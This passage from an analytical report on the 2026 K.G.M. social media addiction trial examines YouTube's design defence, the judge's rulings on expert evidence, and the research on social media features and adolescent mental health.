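A YouTube strategy document contains the line "YouTube no longer SMP if we remove social features." Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026) takes SMP to mean "social media platform". The group found the line among exhibits in the separate federal litigation, and there is no sign that K.G.M.'s jury saw it. Without the surrounding discussion, it is hard to know why anyone was considering removing the features. If the group's reading of SMP is right, somebody at YouTube thought its social features made it a social media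 platform, which is roughly what K.G.M.'s side argued.

### Who chooses the next video

Li showed screenshots of an Ariana Grande music video and highlights from an American football game to show that viewers arrive with something in mind. Oman Observer's *YouTube argues it isn't social media in trial* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes him describing the recommendation software: "It's just asking you what you like to watch."

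Years before the trial, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer and now its chief executive, told Cheddar that people had first used YouTube as a search engine, but that artificial intelligence by then drove 70% of viewing. The figure covers all users, not children in particular. Many users probably searched for one video and then watched several that the software had picked.

K.G.M.'s recorded use looks very different. According to Li, she spent 29 minutes a day on YouTube between 2020 and 2024, only four of them (about 14%) on videos that YouTube surfaced automatically, and much of the rest was music. These figures fit Li's account well, but they start when she was at least 13 and, as Mark Lanier argued, exclude what she watched while logged out.

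Li then overstated the point. TheWrap's *YouTube Argues It's Designed for Entertainment, Not Addiction* quotes him as saying that she spent "little more than a minute a day" using the features her lawyers called addictive. That figure covers only her time on Shorts, but her lawyers also blamed recommendations and autoplay. By Li's own figures, the total should be at least the four minutes she spent on automatically surfaced videos, which is still little enough to support his argument.

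Goodrow, who built the recommendation algorithm, argued that endless scrolling would be a failure for YouTube. He said viewers who scroll will "get kind of frustrated" because the software has not found what they want. On his second day of testimony, he told jurors that the recommendation engine is designed to limit such scrolling (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial*).

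He is probably right about YouTube's home page, where a person scrolls past pictures of videos to find one to play. On Shorts, each swipe starts the next video, so people watch as they scroll. Autoplay needs no scrolling. Software that quickly finds a video someone likes could reduce scrolling and still keep a child watching until midnight, which is closer to what K.G.M. alleged. Mark Lanier called the result a "treadmill of continuous checking". Goodrow answered, "we don't want anybody to be addicted to anything".

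### Timers, break prompts and parental controls

Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep watching YouTube. He said the company had therefore introduced timers that show how long a person has been watching and prompts to take a break. It had also built the separate version for children. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Jury deliberations underway in landmark social media addiction trial against Meta, Google*, Li pointed in closing arguments to safety features that K.G.M.'s family had reportedly not used.

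These tools are real evidence that YouTube took care, and parents have some responsibility for what a 6-year-old watches. But the tools have the same weakness as Instagram's optional ones, and account controls do little for a child who watches without signing in, as Mark Lanier said K.G.M. often did.

Optional tools have a poor record on other platforms. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm* summarises internal documents in which screen-time limits and break reminders often reached fewer than 2% of young users. The report covers Meta and TikTok, so YouTube's figures could be better, but YouTube would have to produce them to show that.

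Two documents from the federal litigation suggest that YouTube's staff saw gaps in its protections. There is no sign that K.G.M.'s jury saw either one. In a 2024 draft on teenagers' wellbeing, the youth product team wrote that "we fall behind most popular Social Media Platforms" on time limits for the app and on showing people their viewing habits. According to a September 2021 document, the team had looked into a feature to help late-night viewers fall asleep, but it "wasn't as high a ROI" (return on investment) as other projects.

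The 2021 document shows that YouTube ranked the sleep feature below other projects, but not that it did so to make money. The quoted line comes from a plan for digital wellbeing work, where "return" could mean the benefit to users for each month of engineering time. The Tech Oversight Project's conclusion that protecting children's sleep "wasn't profitable enough" therefore goes further than the quotation supports.

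### Set against the case on Meta

Rachel Lanier cites nine numbered exhibits from Meta and five from Google. Meta's included staff research on which teenagers were most vulnerable, and emails in which executives weighed a "notable well-being risk" against growth and then lifted the ban on the filters. Nothing on her list shows YouTube's leaders having a similar debate. The Google exhibits are mostly about goals for growth, and Harris's slides are the only internal warning among them.

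K.G.M.'s side also had Boland and Béjar tell the jury how Meta's leaders thought, but Rachel Lanier names no former YouTube employee who testified about how YouTube's leaders thought.

A brief for six school districts in the federal litigation has a similar imbalance. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) has about 65 pages on Meta's conduct and 35 on YouTube's. It has about 12 pages on what Meta knew about harm and 3 on what YouTube knew. Page counts are a crude measure, and this was a different case, but the plaintiffs' lawyers there had every reason to use all the evidence they had.

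YouTube may have known more than K.G.M.'s jury learned. The federal exhibits include a 2018 strategy document estimating that 32 million people aged 13 to 24, about 10% of that age group on YouTube, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. According to the document, about 7% of teenagers watched past midnight on school nights, and teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems. This association does not show that late viewing caused the problems, since troubled teenagers may sleep badly anyway. A parent's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes another Google study from 2018, which concluded that one in five teenagers would count as addicted if psychiatrists' diagnostic criteria applied to watching gaming videos. The case against YouTube would have looked more like the one against Meta if documents like these had been in evidence.

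After the verdict, YouTube argued that nothing at trial could support an inference that it "actually believed its service was harming youth" and consciously disregarded that belief, according to MyNewsLA. This was an argument against punitive damages and would not defeat the negligence or warning claims, which did not require actual belief.

YouTube has a point about what its executives actually believed. Goodrow testified that he had let his own children watch for five or six hours a day, which he called "very good" for them (Clough, 2026, *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids*). The remark may have sounded complacent to jurors, but a father who thought YouTube was dangerous would be unlikely to make it.

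Mark Lanier did, however, show Goodrow internal documents that referred to outside research on the harmful effects of watching too much video. Goodrow's explanation for the timers and break prompts also implies that YouTube knew children might lose sleep. But knowing this falls well short of believing that the service was causing depression or body dysmorphia, so jurors had to infer more in YouTube's case than in Meta's.

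Judge Kuhl nevertheless let the punitive award stand. She found substantial evidence that YouTube had put "its own profits" ahead of the safety of its minor users, according to the passage quoted by the Social Media Victims Law Center. She wrote that the evidence against Meta showed "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety. The plaintiff's lawyers chose both quotations, so the milder wording about YouTube may not reflect the whole ruling, but it matches the difference between the two companies' documents.

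## Expert testimony on addiction and harm

The companies' documents could show what Meta and YouTube knew, but K.G.M. also needed experts to explain how a feature such as autoplay could make a teenager ill. The companies tried to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that on 22 September 2025 Judge Kuhl let ten of the eleven testify about general causation. The ruling applied to the whole coordinated proceeding, so not all ten were witnesses for K.G.M.

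According to press accounts, three of them testified before her jury. The psychiatrists Anna Lembke and Kara Bagot made the medical case, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, spoke about the company's design and safety work. The defence called Sonia Krishna, a child and adolescent psychiatrist from Austin, Texas.

### The Sargon test

California judges screen expert opinions under a test from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 decision by the state supreme court. A judge must exclude an opinion if it relies on material that an expert could not reasonably use, if the material the expert relied on does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge examines the expert's method, not the conclusion. If two qualified experts use sound methods but disagree, both can testify and the jury decides whom to believe.

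Kuhl relied on two later appellate decisions to decide how far an expert can go beyond the published research. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a man blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded three experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may reach a conclusion that no study has stated, as long as the expert uses an accepted method to reason from the available data.

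The companies preferred a 2023 decision about the diabetes drug Onglyza. The plaintiffs' expert in that case had relied on a single trial, whose researchers warned that its finding on heart failure might be a false positive. He had not considered other human studies that found no link. The appeals court agreed that his opinion was unsound.

Most of the social media experts had reviewed dozens of studies of different kinds, which put them closer to *Garner*. The test removes only opinions that are clearly unreliable, so Joseph VanZandt and the other lead lawyers for the plaintiffs overstated the ruling when they said it "affirms the strength of the scientific evidence".

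### Could the experts separate features from posts?

The companies' broadest objection was that the experts had not separated the effects of features from the effects of posts, for which the companies could not be liable. Bagot's deposition supported this objection. A lawyer asked whether she knew of any study in which everyone saw the same posts but only some people had a particular feature. She could not name one offhand, and said that content was "sort of intertwined with the features".

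In the Los Angeles Superior Court ruling, Kuhl answered that features and content can both cause harm, so the experts did not have to rule content out. She later gave the same answer in K.G.M.'s own case. She also noted that many of the studies linked social media use to poor mental health regardless of what people were viewing. In her view, this "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral" and come from features the platforms share.

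That last inference is weak. Suppose researchers find that teenagers who watch more television sleep worse, whatever they watch. Autoplay might be keeping them up, but so might the programmes, since nearly all programmes are made to hold attention. To isolate the effect of autoplay, the researchers would have to show two groups the same programmes and turn autoplay on for only one. Bagot could not name a study of that kind. Kuhl had to decide only whether the inference was reasonable enough for a jury to hear, so the evidence still had this gap at trial.

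### Did they read too much into the studies?

The companies also accused the experts of picking favourable studies and overstating them. Kuhl said she could judge this only one expert at a time. Cingel, the media researcher, had cited an Icelandic study that warned that the link it found might not be causal and might be too small to matter clinically. Gary Goldfield, another of the plaintiffs' experts, had left a National Academies of Sciences report out of his review. The report concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Goldfield testified that he had read it and disagreed with its methods.

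Kuhl left all of this for cross-examination because neither man's opinion depended on one study. Bagot had explained that the best kind of evidence, a double-blind trial, is missing because neither the researchers nor the participants in such a trial can know who is getting the treatment, and people know when they are using Instagram. Psychiatrists therefore look for the same result across many weaker studies.

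This approach is reasonable, but it cannot remove a flaw that all the studies share. If researchers cannot determine from one survey whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more social media, a hundred similar surveys will not settle the question. Some of the experts also relied on experiments and on studies that followed the same people over time, which are better suited to answering it.

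Several experts used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including the strength of the association, whether the supposed cause came first and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies objected that the experts had applied the criteria to many disorders and several platforms at once. They cited a federal case about acetaminophen in pregnancy, in which the judge rejected an analysis that combined autism with other conditions. Kuhl replied that those plaintiffs had sued over two specific disorders, whereas the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of mental harm.

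She addressed the grouping of platforms by quoting Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrics professor, who noted that doctors warn people about cigarettes without testing every brand. The comparison works for features the apps share, but less well for YouTube, which Bagot admitted people sometimes use in ways that are not social media. Kuhl concluded that a plaintiff would have to show harm from YouTube's social media features, "rather than from watching videos on YouTube".

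The companies hurt their credibility by misquoting the experts. They attributed a damaging line to Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, and cited a YouTube video in which she did not say it. Judge Carolyn Kuhl wrote that such mistakes "do not inspire confidence".

### What the experts could not say

Kuhl excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves and has served on an expert panel for Meta. The plaintiffs wanted her to testify that social media design can contribute to self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. But she had not reviewed the research systematically, and the plaintiffs could not identify a reliable method behind her opinion. Kuhl reasoned that experience with patients may qualify a psychologist to explain one patient's injury, but not to say whether notifications cause self-harm in general.

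Kuhl limited Béjar's testimony for a similar reason. He could say that infinite scroll, likes and notifications encourage excessive use, because he had spent decades testing such features, but as an engineer he could not give an expert opinion that they cause mental illness.

Mekelburg (2025) reported in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Kuhl barred all the experts from discussing the companies' intent. Her written ruling is narrower. She barred Bagot from giving opinions on their intent, and barred both Bagot and Goldfield from saying what the companies knew or should have known. She explained that Goldfield had no special expertise that would help a jury decide what a company knew.

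The experts could still use company documents to support their medical opinions, which made the limit hard to enforce. Lembke told jurors that Meta used the term "Problematic Internet Use" internally and was "working hard not to call it addiction", according to Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial*. This is close to an opinion about Meta's motives.

### Lembke on reward and tolerance

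Lembke heads a Stanford clinic for people who have an addiction along with another psychiatric disorder. She testified on 10 and 13 February 2026 and defined addiction as continued, compulsive use of a substance or a behaviour "despite harm to self or others". Her testimony and her earlier written report describe how an app could produce it:

1. People need contact with others and find it rewarding. An app makes social rewards easier to get, more plentiful, newer and less predictable. Lembke said that features such as infinite scroll and personalised recommendations help to turn human connection into something like a drug.
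2. These rewards temporarily increase the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward pathway.
3. With repeated use, the brain adapts by cutting its own dopamine and the receptors that respond to it.
4. Some people then have too little dopamine activity when they are not using the app. They find it harder to feel pleasure and easier to feel pain, and they need more of the app to get the same effect.
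5. Notifications set off cravings. By now the person returns mainly to escape feeling bad.
6. The use continues even as it causes harm, which in her view can include depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm.

The companies had objected before trial that Lembke had no study measuring how much dopamine people release while using social media. Kuhl accepted that no such study existed but allowed Lembke to reason by analogy with other addictions. The analogy makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is. Food and money also activate the brain's reward system, so the question is whether a feed activates it strongly and often enough to cause the changes in steps 3 and 4.

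Lembke also told the jury that behavioural studies had concluded that addiction to YouTube and Instagram is real and can hurt mental health, according to *Stanford Prof Tells Jury Studies Confirm Social Media Addiction* (Clough, 2026).

Some of Lembke's testimony went beyond what the jury could count against the companies. Swift (2026) reported in *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial* that she blamed the algorithms and eight other features, whereas K.G.M.'s case rested on six. Lembke also criticised Instagram's age checks, and her list of harms included cyberbullying and sexual exploitation, which other users commit.

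### How the experts recognised an addiction

Lembke said in her deposition that there is "no brain scan or blood test to diagnose addiction", so a psychiatrist has to judge by behaviour. Her report condensed the usual criteria for alcohol and drug disorders into "4 Cs" and added tolerance and withdrawal. A person doesn't need to show every sign for a diagnosis. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

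| Sign | What it means | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Using more than intended, or failing to cut back | A girl opens an app for ten minutes and stops after two hours |
| Compulsion | Preoccupation with using, despite wanting to abstain | She deletes the app, then thinks about it all through class |
| Craving | A strong physical or mental state of wanting | Her phone buzzes and she feels she has to look |
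| Consequences | Continuing although the use causes problems | Her grades fall, but she keeps watching at night |
| Tolerance | Needing more for the same effect | Half an hour used to satisfy her |
| Withdrawal | Distress when not using | A weekend without the phone leaves her anxious |

None of these signs requires a particular number of hours. Telzer said by "heavy" use she mostly meant habitual checking that interferes with daily life, and Cingel thought even two minutes could be harmful if it interrupted sleep. Their testimony partly answers YouTube's argument that half an hour a day is too little for an addiction. But Lembke listed frequency of use among the signs she looks for, so a low average is still evidence against addiction.

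The companies' main criticism was that these signs could apply to almost anything people enjoy. At Lembke's deposition, their lawyers asked about somebody who runs three miles every other day and gets irritable after missing a run. She said she would not call that an addiction, because nothing suggested compulsive use or real harm. They also asked about Victorian novels, and she said only that an addiction to them was possible.

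Meta brought up fiction again at the trial. In an aggressive cross-examination, its lawyer challenged Lembke's honesty and mentioned her reading of vampire romances with graphic sex scenes, Swift reported. The lawyer may have meant that people can overdo many harmless things, which is fair, but it does not show that all of them are equally easy to overdo. A novel ends, and its contents do not change to keep a particular reader up. Lembke thinks the way an app delivers its videos matters more than their content.

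Estimates of how common social media addiction is depend heavily on where psychiatrists set the threshold. *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Lembke's statement that about 40% of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now come with social media addiction. Those teenagers were already in treatment, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate among teenagers in general. Bagot put the rate at 25% to 30% in a national study of nearly 12,000 young people. If the rate is that high across a generation, either the addiction is extremely common or the threshold includes a good deal of ordinary heavy use.

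### Bagot on the adolescent brain

Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, testified for four days between 27 February and 4 March. She is an investigator in that national study, which has scanned children's brains since 2016. In her written report, she said that the brain circuits that handle emotion and social life are still immature in adolescents, which makes them more sensitive to social information, more impulsive about rewards and more preoccupied with what their peers think. In her view, features of the apps exploit those weaknesses.

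Bagot also testified that repeated exposure can change how the brain responds, and that the brain keeps developing until about age 25. She said that addictions to substances and to behaviours look almost alike in the brain (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*). For this part of her opinion, she drew on research into drugs, internet use and gaming as well as social media. Before trial, she had agreed that neither of two brain studies she cited found that likes cause teenagers mental harm. She used the studies to support a link between brain changes and compulsive use, so linking these to mental illness required other evidence.

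She described that step as a snowball. In her account, social media use alone creates the addiction, and the addiction and the other stresses in a young person's life then make each other worse. This theory suited K.G.M.'s case because the substantial factor test allows for several causes. It was also hard to test on one person, since a bad home life is equally consistent with her theory and Meta's explanation.

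Bagot also argued that an addiction can move from one platform to another. She compared YouTube to a machete that had cleared a path through the jungle for K.G.M.'s later addictions. Lembke had told the jury that a person addicted to one thing becomes much more vulnerable to others. But Lembke also said that a "gateway" drug is usually the one that is easiest to get. This suggests that many children may simply start with YouTube because it is free and easy to find, and move to Instagram when their friends do, so the order alone does not show that YouTube made Instagram harder to resist.

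### A diagnosis the manual does not contain

Social media addiction is not in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11. Lembke had admitted this before the trial. Kuhl ruled that the omission was no reason to exclude an expert but that the companies could use it in cross-examination, and they did.

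Bagot responded that the association "recognizes social media addiction" and has other publications that offer guidance. Christakis's report quotes the association describing social media addiction as "problematic and compulsive use". The association has not made it a formal diagnosis.

Krishna told the jury she would not use the word "addiction" at all. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she called the word stigmatizing and said the DSM uses the term "use disorders" instead. Lembke makes the same point about the manual's vocabulary in her report. But the DSM also calls opioid addiction "opioid use disorder", so its wording is not evidence that social media isn't addictive. A better argument against social media addiction is that the DSM lists no use disorder for social media. This suggests that psychiatrists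 have not yet agreed on how to define the condition, though people may still have it.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt acknowledged in his opening statement that many mental health professionals believe social media addiction can exist. But he argued that the professionals who treated K.G.M. had not diagnosed her with it.

Lembke gave the jury a reason to discount that argument. She said that people rarely recognise their own social media addiction, and that a therapist without training in addiction may look for underlying causes and miss it. Therapists may also avoid a diagnosis that is not in the diagnostic manual. These explanations are plausible, but they make it hard ever to use a patient's records as evidence against the theory.

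Schmidt pointed out that Bagot had never diagnosed any of her adolescent patients with social media addiction. Bagot answered that she typically doesn't tell children they have an addiction because she doesn't want them to feel stigmatized. Her answer doesn't fully explain why she had never made the diagnosis. Lembke said she had diagnosed people with social media addiction.

The companies preferred to say "problematic use", as Adam Mosseri did. Jurors also saw a recorded deposition of Elena Davis, a Meta user experience manager. Soon after joining the company in 2018, she had presented research that disputed claims of addiction, and had suggested reframing the "addiction narrative" to distinguish social media from substance abuse. She may have wanted to be scientifically accurate or to improve the company's publicity.

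Bagot testified that social media "addiction", "overuse", "problematic use" and "compulsive use" all refer to equivalent disorders. This definition helps K.G.M. if the companies admit to problematic use, because they would also be admitting to addiction. But Mosseri used "problematic use" to mean something far milder than the condition in Lembke's table. When witnesses use one term for both, it is easy to overstate how many people are ill.

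K.G.M. could win without proving an addiction, but the term still mattered because jurors may be more willing to blame a teenager or her parents for a bad habit than for an illness that has weakened her control.

### Views that had changed

The companies argued that several experts had said something different before joining the litigation. YouTube's lawyer cited a 2020 lecture in which Bagot spoke positively about YouTube's effect on children. Before the trial, the companies also cited a 2024 paper she co-wrote, which described many questions about social media and the adolescent brain as unanswered. Bagot said her views had changed as far more research appeared. Kuhl added that the paper was meant to suggest future research, so it focused on what was unknown.

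The companies' complaint about Lembke was weaker. They quoted her testimony in opioid lawsuits, where she had defined addiction in terms of substances, but Kuhl noted that those lawsuits concerned only substances. Lembke had also discussed compulsive use of digital media in her 2021 book, *Dopamine Nation*, so she had not invented the idea for this case.

Christakis and Telzer had made earlier statements that were harder to reconcile with their expert opinions, though there is no sign that K.G.M.'s jury heard from either. In a 2019 editorial, Christakis wrote that "content drives any observed effects" of media use, which is close to the companies' position. Kuhl read the line in context as a warning against measuring only the time people spend on media. Telzer told *The New York Times* in 2023 that researchers could not make causal claims about social media changing the brain. Kuhl thought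 this referred to one study, and Telzer said the evidence had since grown enormously.

That explanation is less convincing for a paper Telzer co-wrote in 2025, the year Kuhl ruled on her evidence. It called the links between adolescents' social media use and their well-being "inconclusive". Kuhl observed that the paper had five authors, who may not have reviewed the same research as Telzer for her report. This was enough to let Telzer testify, but the paper is good evidence that the science was less settled than her report implied.

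### Krishna on coping

Krishna, who testified on 10 March, accepted that some teenagers use social media too much. In her experience, they are usually trying to cope with an underlying psychiatric disorder, and the compulsive use usually goes away once she treats the disorder. She thought genetics was the most important cause of most mental disorders. She said K.G.M. had used the apps heavily but was not addicted.

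The plaintiff's experts largely agreed that teenagers use social media to cope. Lembke said it would be natural for a child who felt unsupported or suffered verbal abuse at home to "turn to a self-soothing mechanism". But unlike Krishna, they thought this coping could become an illness of its own, as drinking to get through a bad year can.

Krishna's experience with patients is some evidence for her view, but it also fits the other view. A man who drinks because he is depressed may drink less once his depression lifts, even if the drinking had made the depression worse. Christakis had conceded in his report that sadness could lead to social media use and not the reverse, but he thought it more likely that each contributes to the other.

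Mark Lanier attacked Krishna's qualifications and independence. She acknowledged that she had not completed a fellowship in addiction, though she treats patients with addiction disorders. Lanier also suggested that she had attended several strategy meetings with defence lawyers and then prompted K.G.M. to describe social media as a coping mechanism. Krishna said she had also asked many open-ended questions. Lembke and Bagot had much stronger credentials in addiction, but Krishna's training was relevant to the other disorders that might explain a teenager's distress.

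### What was left to the jurors

Experts could tell the jury that compulsive use exists, how features might produce it and which illnesses tend to accompany it, but they could not measure how much harm came from autoplay and how much from the videos it played. The companies had asked how jurors could ignore the part of an expert's opinion about content if the experts could not separate the effects of content from those of the features.

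Kuhl answered with the example of a woman who is wrongly fired while going through a divorce and becomes too depressed to leave the house. A jury has to decide how much of her distress the employer caused. Kuhl admitted that separating design from content "may not be an easy task", but thought it was the same kind of task. Her example is easier in one respect, because people often get divorced without being fired. Jurors therefore have some idea of what a divorce does on its own, whereas nobody on K.G.M.'s jury had seen Instagram's features without its posts.

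Bagot and Krishna each gave a general opinion about social media and a specific one about K.G.M., whom each had interviewed for only a few hours. A juror could accept Bagot's account of how addiction works and still doubt that it applied to K.G.M. To decide whether it did, the jurors had to turn to her testimony and medical records.

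## Published studies of the features and of young people's mental health

Most of the research behind the experts' opinions compares how much young people use social media with how they feel. Very few of these studies tested a feature such as autoplay by turning it off for some people and then measuring their mental health. Early studies mostly measured hours of use, as Michigan Public (2026) reported two days after the verdict, and researchers have only recently focused on particular design elements.

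Press accounts of the trial rarely name individual studies. The best guide to the studies is Judge Kuhl's September 2025 ruling on the experts, which quotes their reports and the companies' criticisms at length. K.G.M.'s jury probably did not hear about every study in the ruling.

### Surveys at one point in time

In the simplest kind of study, researchers ask a large group of teenagers, once, about their social media use and their mood. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey does this with American high school students. Christakis, the pediatrics professor, cited a government analysis of the survey data, and the Los Angeles Superior Court ruling reproduces the figures. Frequent users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness than other students, a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide and a 16% higher risk of making a suicide plan. These are relative figures, so if 30 in 100 of the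 other students felt persistently sad, about 40 in 100 frequent users would.

"Frequent" use probably did not mean extreme use. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of students in the 2023 survey used social media at least several times a day. If the analysis used that cut-off, it compared most American teenagers with a minority who used social media less often. That comparison would reveal little about a girl who once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a day. Frequent users also reported more online bullying, which may explain part of their sadness. The companies were not liable for that bullying.

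Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known sceptical result in 2019. They found a correlation of −0.056 between adolescents' daily hours on social media and their psychological well-being. A correlation of −1 would mean that well-being fell in perfect step with hours, and 0 would mean no such relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in well-being associated with differences in hours, about 0.3%. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 52 in every 100 heavier-than-average users would have below-average well-being, compared with 48 in every 100 lighter users.

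Orben and Przybylski argued that this association was too small to matter. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University and another of the plaintiffs' experts, objected that their paper was mainly about screens in general, including television, phone calls and owning a computer. She is right about the paper's focus, but the −0.056 concerned social media specifically. She correctly reads that number as another case of heavier users feeling worse.

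An average for all teenagers can also hide differences between them. Cingel, the media researcher, cited a large British survey that linked social media use to online harassment, poor sleep, lower self-esteem and poorer body image. The links were stronger among girls.

The companies also complained that many of the studies relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use. Random mistakes in those estimates would usually make a real link between use and unhappiness look weaker. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours more than happy ones do, the link will look stronger than it is.

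### Why a correlation does not show the cause

Suppose a researcher surveys 100 fourteen-year-olds, half of whom spend more than three hours a day on social media. Of the 50 heavy users, 20 are depressed, compared with 10 of the 50 light users. Social media might have made the heavy users depressed, or depressed teenagers might scroll because they don't feel up to much else.

It is also possible that something else causes both. Suppose 40 of the teenagers live in homes with constant conflict, and the researcher sorts the results by home:

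| | Depressed heavy users | Depressed light users |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with conflict | 18 of 30 | 6 of 10 |
| Calm homes | 2 of 20 | 4 of 40 |
| All | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

In homes with conflict, 60% of teenagers are depressed, compared with 10% in calm homes. Within each kind of home, the rate is the same for heavy and light users of social media. Heavy users are more often depressed only because more of them come from homes with conflict. This is similar to Meta's explanation of K.G.M.'s troubles. Researchers can correct for home life if they ask about it, but there will always be some other factor they didn't ask about.

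An experiment deals with this by not letting the teenagers choose their group. The researcher tosses a coin for each of the 100 and asks those who get heads to limit social media to half an hour a day for a month. Because the toss doesn't depend on home or mood, each group should start with about 20 teenagers from homes with conflict and about 15 who are depressed. If 15 are still depressed in the group that carried on as usual and only 9 in the group that cut down, cutting down is the most likely reason. With 100 people, a gap of that size could still be due to chance, so a real study would need more.

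### Experiments that reduce or stop use

Twenge reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people randomly assigned to give up or reduce social media for at least two weeks became less lonely and less depressed as a result. This is the plaintiffs' most direct evidence that social media use affects mood, because random assignment rules out the explanations in the example above. The ruling quotes her conclusion but not the size of the effect, which matters a lot if the improvement was slight.

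Participants in these experiments who expect to feel better without Instagram may report that they do. The two-week minimum is also open to question. Lembke's account of withdrawal predicts that people would feel worse at first, which is a reason to exclude shorter experiments, but a reviewer who sets the minimum after seeing the results can make the evidence look more consistent than it is.

The bigger problem for this case is that somebody who gives up Instagram loses the posts and the features together, and jurors could count only the effects of the features. That person's mood could improve because they sleep more without autoplay or because they see fewer photos of thinner girls.

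### Studies that follow the same children

Longitudinal studies question or test the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether heavy use comes before the symptoms. In the Icelandic study that Cingel cited, adolescents who overused several platforms were more likely to have depressive symptoms and panic disorder over the next two years. That order makes it less likely that the depression caused the overuse. But a teenager may be unhappy long before a questionnaire detects it, so the researchers' warning about cause still applies.

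Some of these studies compare the same teenager at different times. If a girl is more anxious in the months when she uses Instagram most, her genes cannot explain the change, because they stayed the same, but her parents' divorce or a new school could.

Bagot works on the largest American project of this kind, the nationwide Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. It has $440 million from the National Institutes of Health and has followed its participants since they were 9 or 10. On 11 February 2026, two days after the trial began, researchers published an analysis of newly released ABCD data. Luciano-Adams reported that problematic social media use was associated with higher odds of later depressive symptoms, attention problems, conduct problems, suicidal behaviour, disturbed sleep and starting to use drugs or alcohol.

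There is no sign that jurors saw that paper, although Bagot told them that the ABCD data link social media addiction to "the gamut of psychological illnesses". Compulsive use may cause this range of problems, perhaps through lost sleep, or it may be an early sign of a general vulnerability that would have caused trouble anyway. The paper is still better evidence than a single survey, because the use came before the problems.

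### Compulsive use and hours of use

The ABCD paper is part of a wider shift away from measuring hours of use. In Cingel's opinion, problematic use is more strongly linked to poor mental health than time spent is. Problematic use is also closer to what K.G.M. alleged, which was that the features left her unable to stop, not simply that she spent too long on the apps.

Researchers measure problematic use with questionnaires. Lembke cited the Social Media Disorder Scale, which has nine questions adapted from the psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder. A follow-up study concluded that the scale was suitable for comparing young adolescents in many countries.

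Part of the stronger link may come from the questions themselves. The criteria Bagot listed in her report include "depression, anger, and/or stress" when social media is unavailable, and use that harms a person's social life, schoolwork or health. A depressed teenager is more likely to meet both, whatever caused the depression, so some of any link between high scores and depression follows from the definition. Studies can reduce this problem by adjusting for how depressed the children were at the start.

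The addiction research that Lembke drew on at trial is good evidence that some people use the apps compulsively, but weaker evidence that doing so makes them ill.

### Brain imaging

The neuroscientist Eva Telzer and her colleagues published the imaging study that appears most in the ruling, where it is called Maza (2023). Over several years, they scanned adolescents' brains as they waited for positive, negative or neutral social feedback. The brain areas involved in reward and self-control responded more strongly over time in those who habitually checked social media, and less strongly in those who did not.

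The two groups' brains therefore developed differently, although a stronger response in a scanner is not an illness. The teenagers had also chosen how often to check. Those who cared most about their peers' opinions may have checked more, and they might have grown more sensitive to feedback even without Instagram.

Another of Telzer's studies, from 2024, found early "neural vulnerabilities" that predicted both addiction-like use and depressive symptoms over five years. If the vulnerability came first, it could explain some of the link between compulsive use and depression. This result makes brain differences poor evidence of damage by an app, but it doesn't clear the companies, because vulnerable children may be the ones a feature harms.

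Gary Goldfield cited further work, including a 2022 study that linked heavier use to less grey matter and a thinner cortex in areas governing reward and planning. He called this research "still in its infancy". He had never seen an imaging study that found no harm, but acknowledged that such studies might exist and that journals may prefer not to publish them. That is a serious reservation, because if those studies stay unpublished, the published ones will consistently show harm even when the effect is small or absent.

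### Experiments on a single feature

Bagot could not name a study that changed a feature while keeping the posts the same. Research on beauty filters comes close in one respect. Cingel cited an experiment by Kleemans and colleagues in which seeing other people's manipulated photos worsened body image immediately afterwards. He also cited work linking editing one's own photos to poorer body image in some adolescents and young adults.

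Those two results are hard to use in support of K.G.M.'s case. The experiment is the stronger evidence of cause, but the companies argued that it showed harm from photos that other users had posted. Harm from editing one's own photos is easier to attribute to the filter, but the evidence Cingel cited for it is only a correlation, and girls who already dislike their looks may edit more.

Researchers who study interface design have run cleaner tests of autoplay and scrolling. Dong and colleagues review several of these tests, and so does *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026). Both papers appeared after the verdict, so the jury did not have them, though some of the experiments they describe are older.

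| Change to the app | Result |
|---|---|
| Autoplay off | Shorter sessions and less viewing each day |
| Infinite scroll and similar features off | 21% less distraction |
| Feed filters and a marker showing that there is nothing new, on Twitter | A greater sense of control, but no change in time spent |
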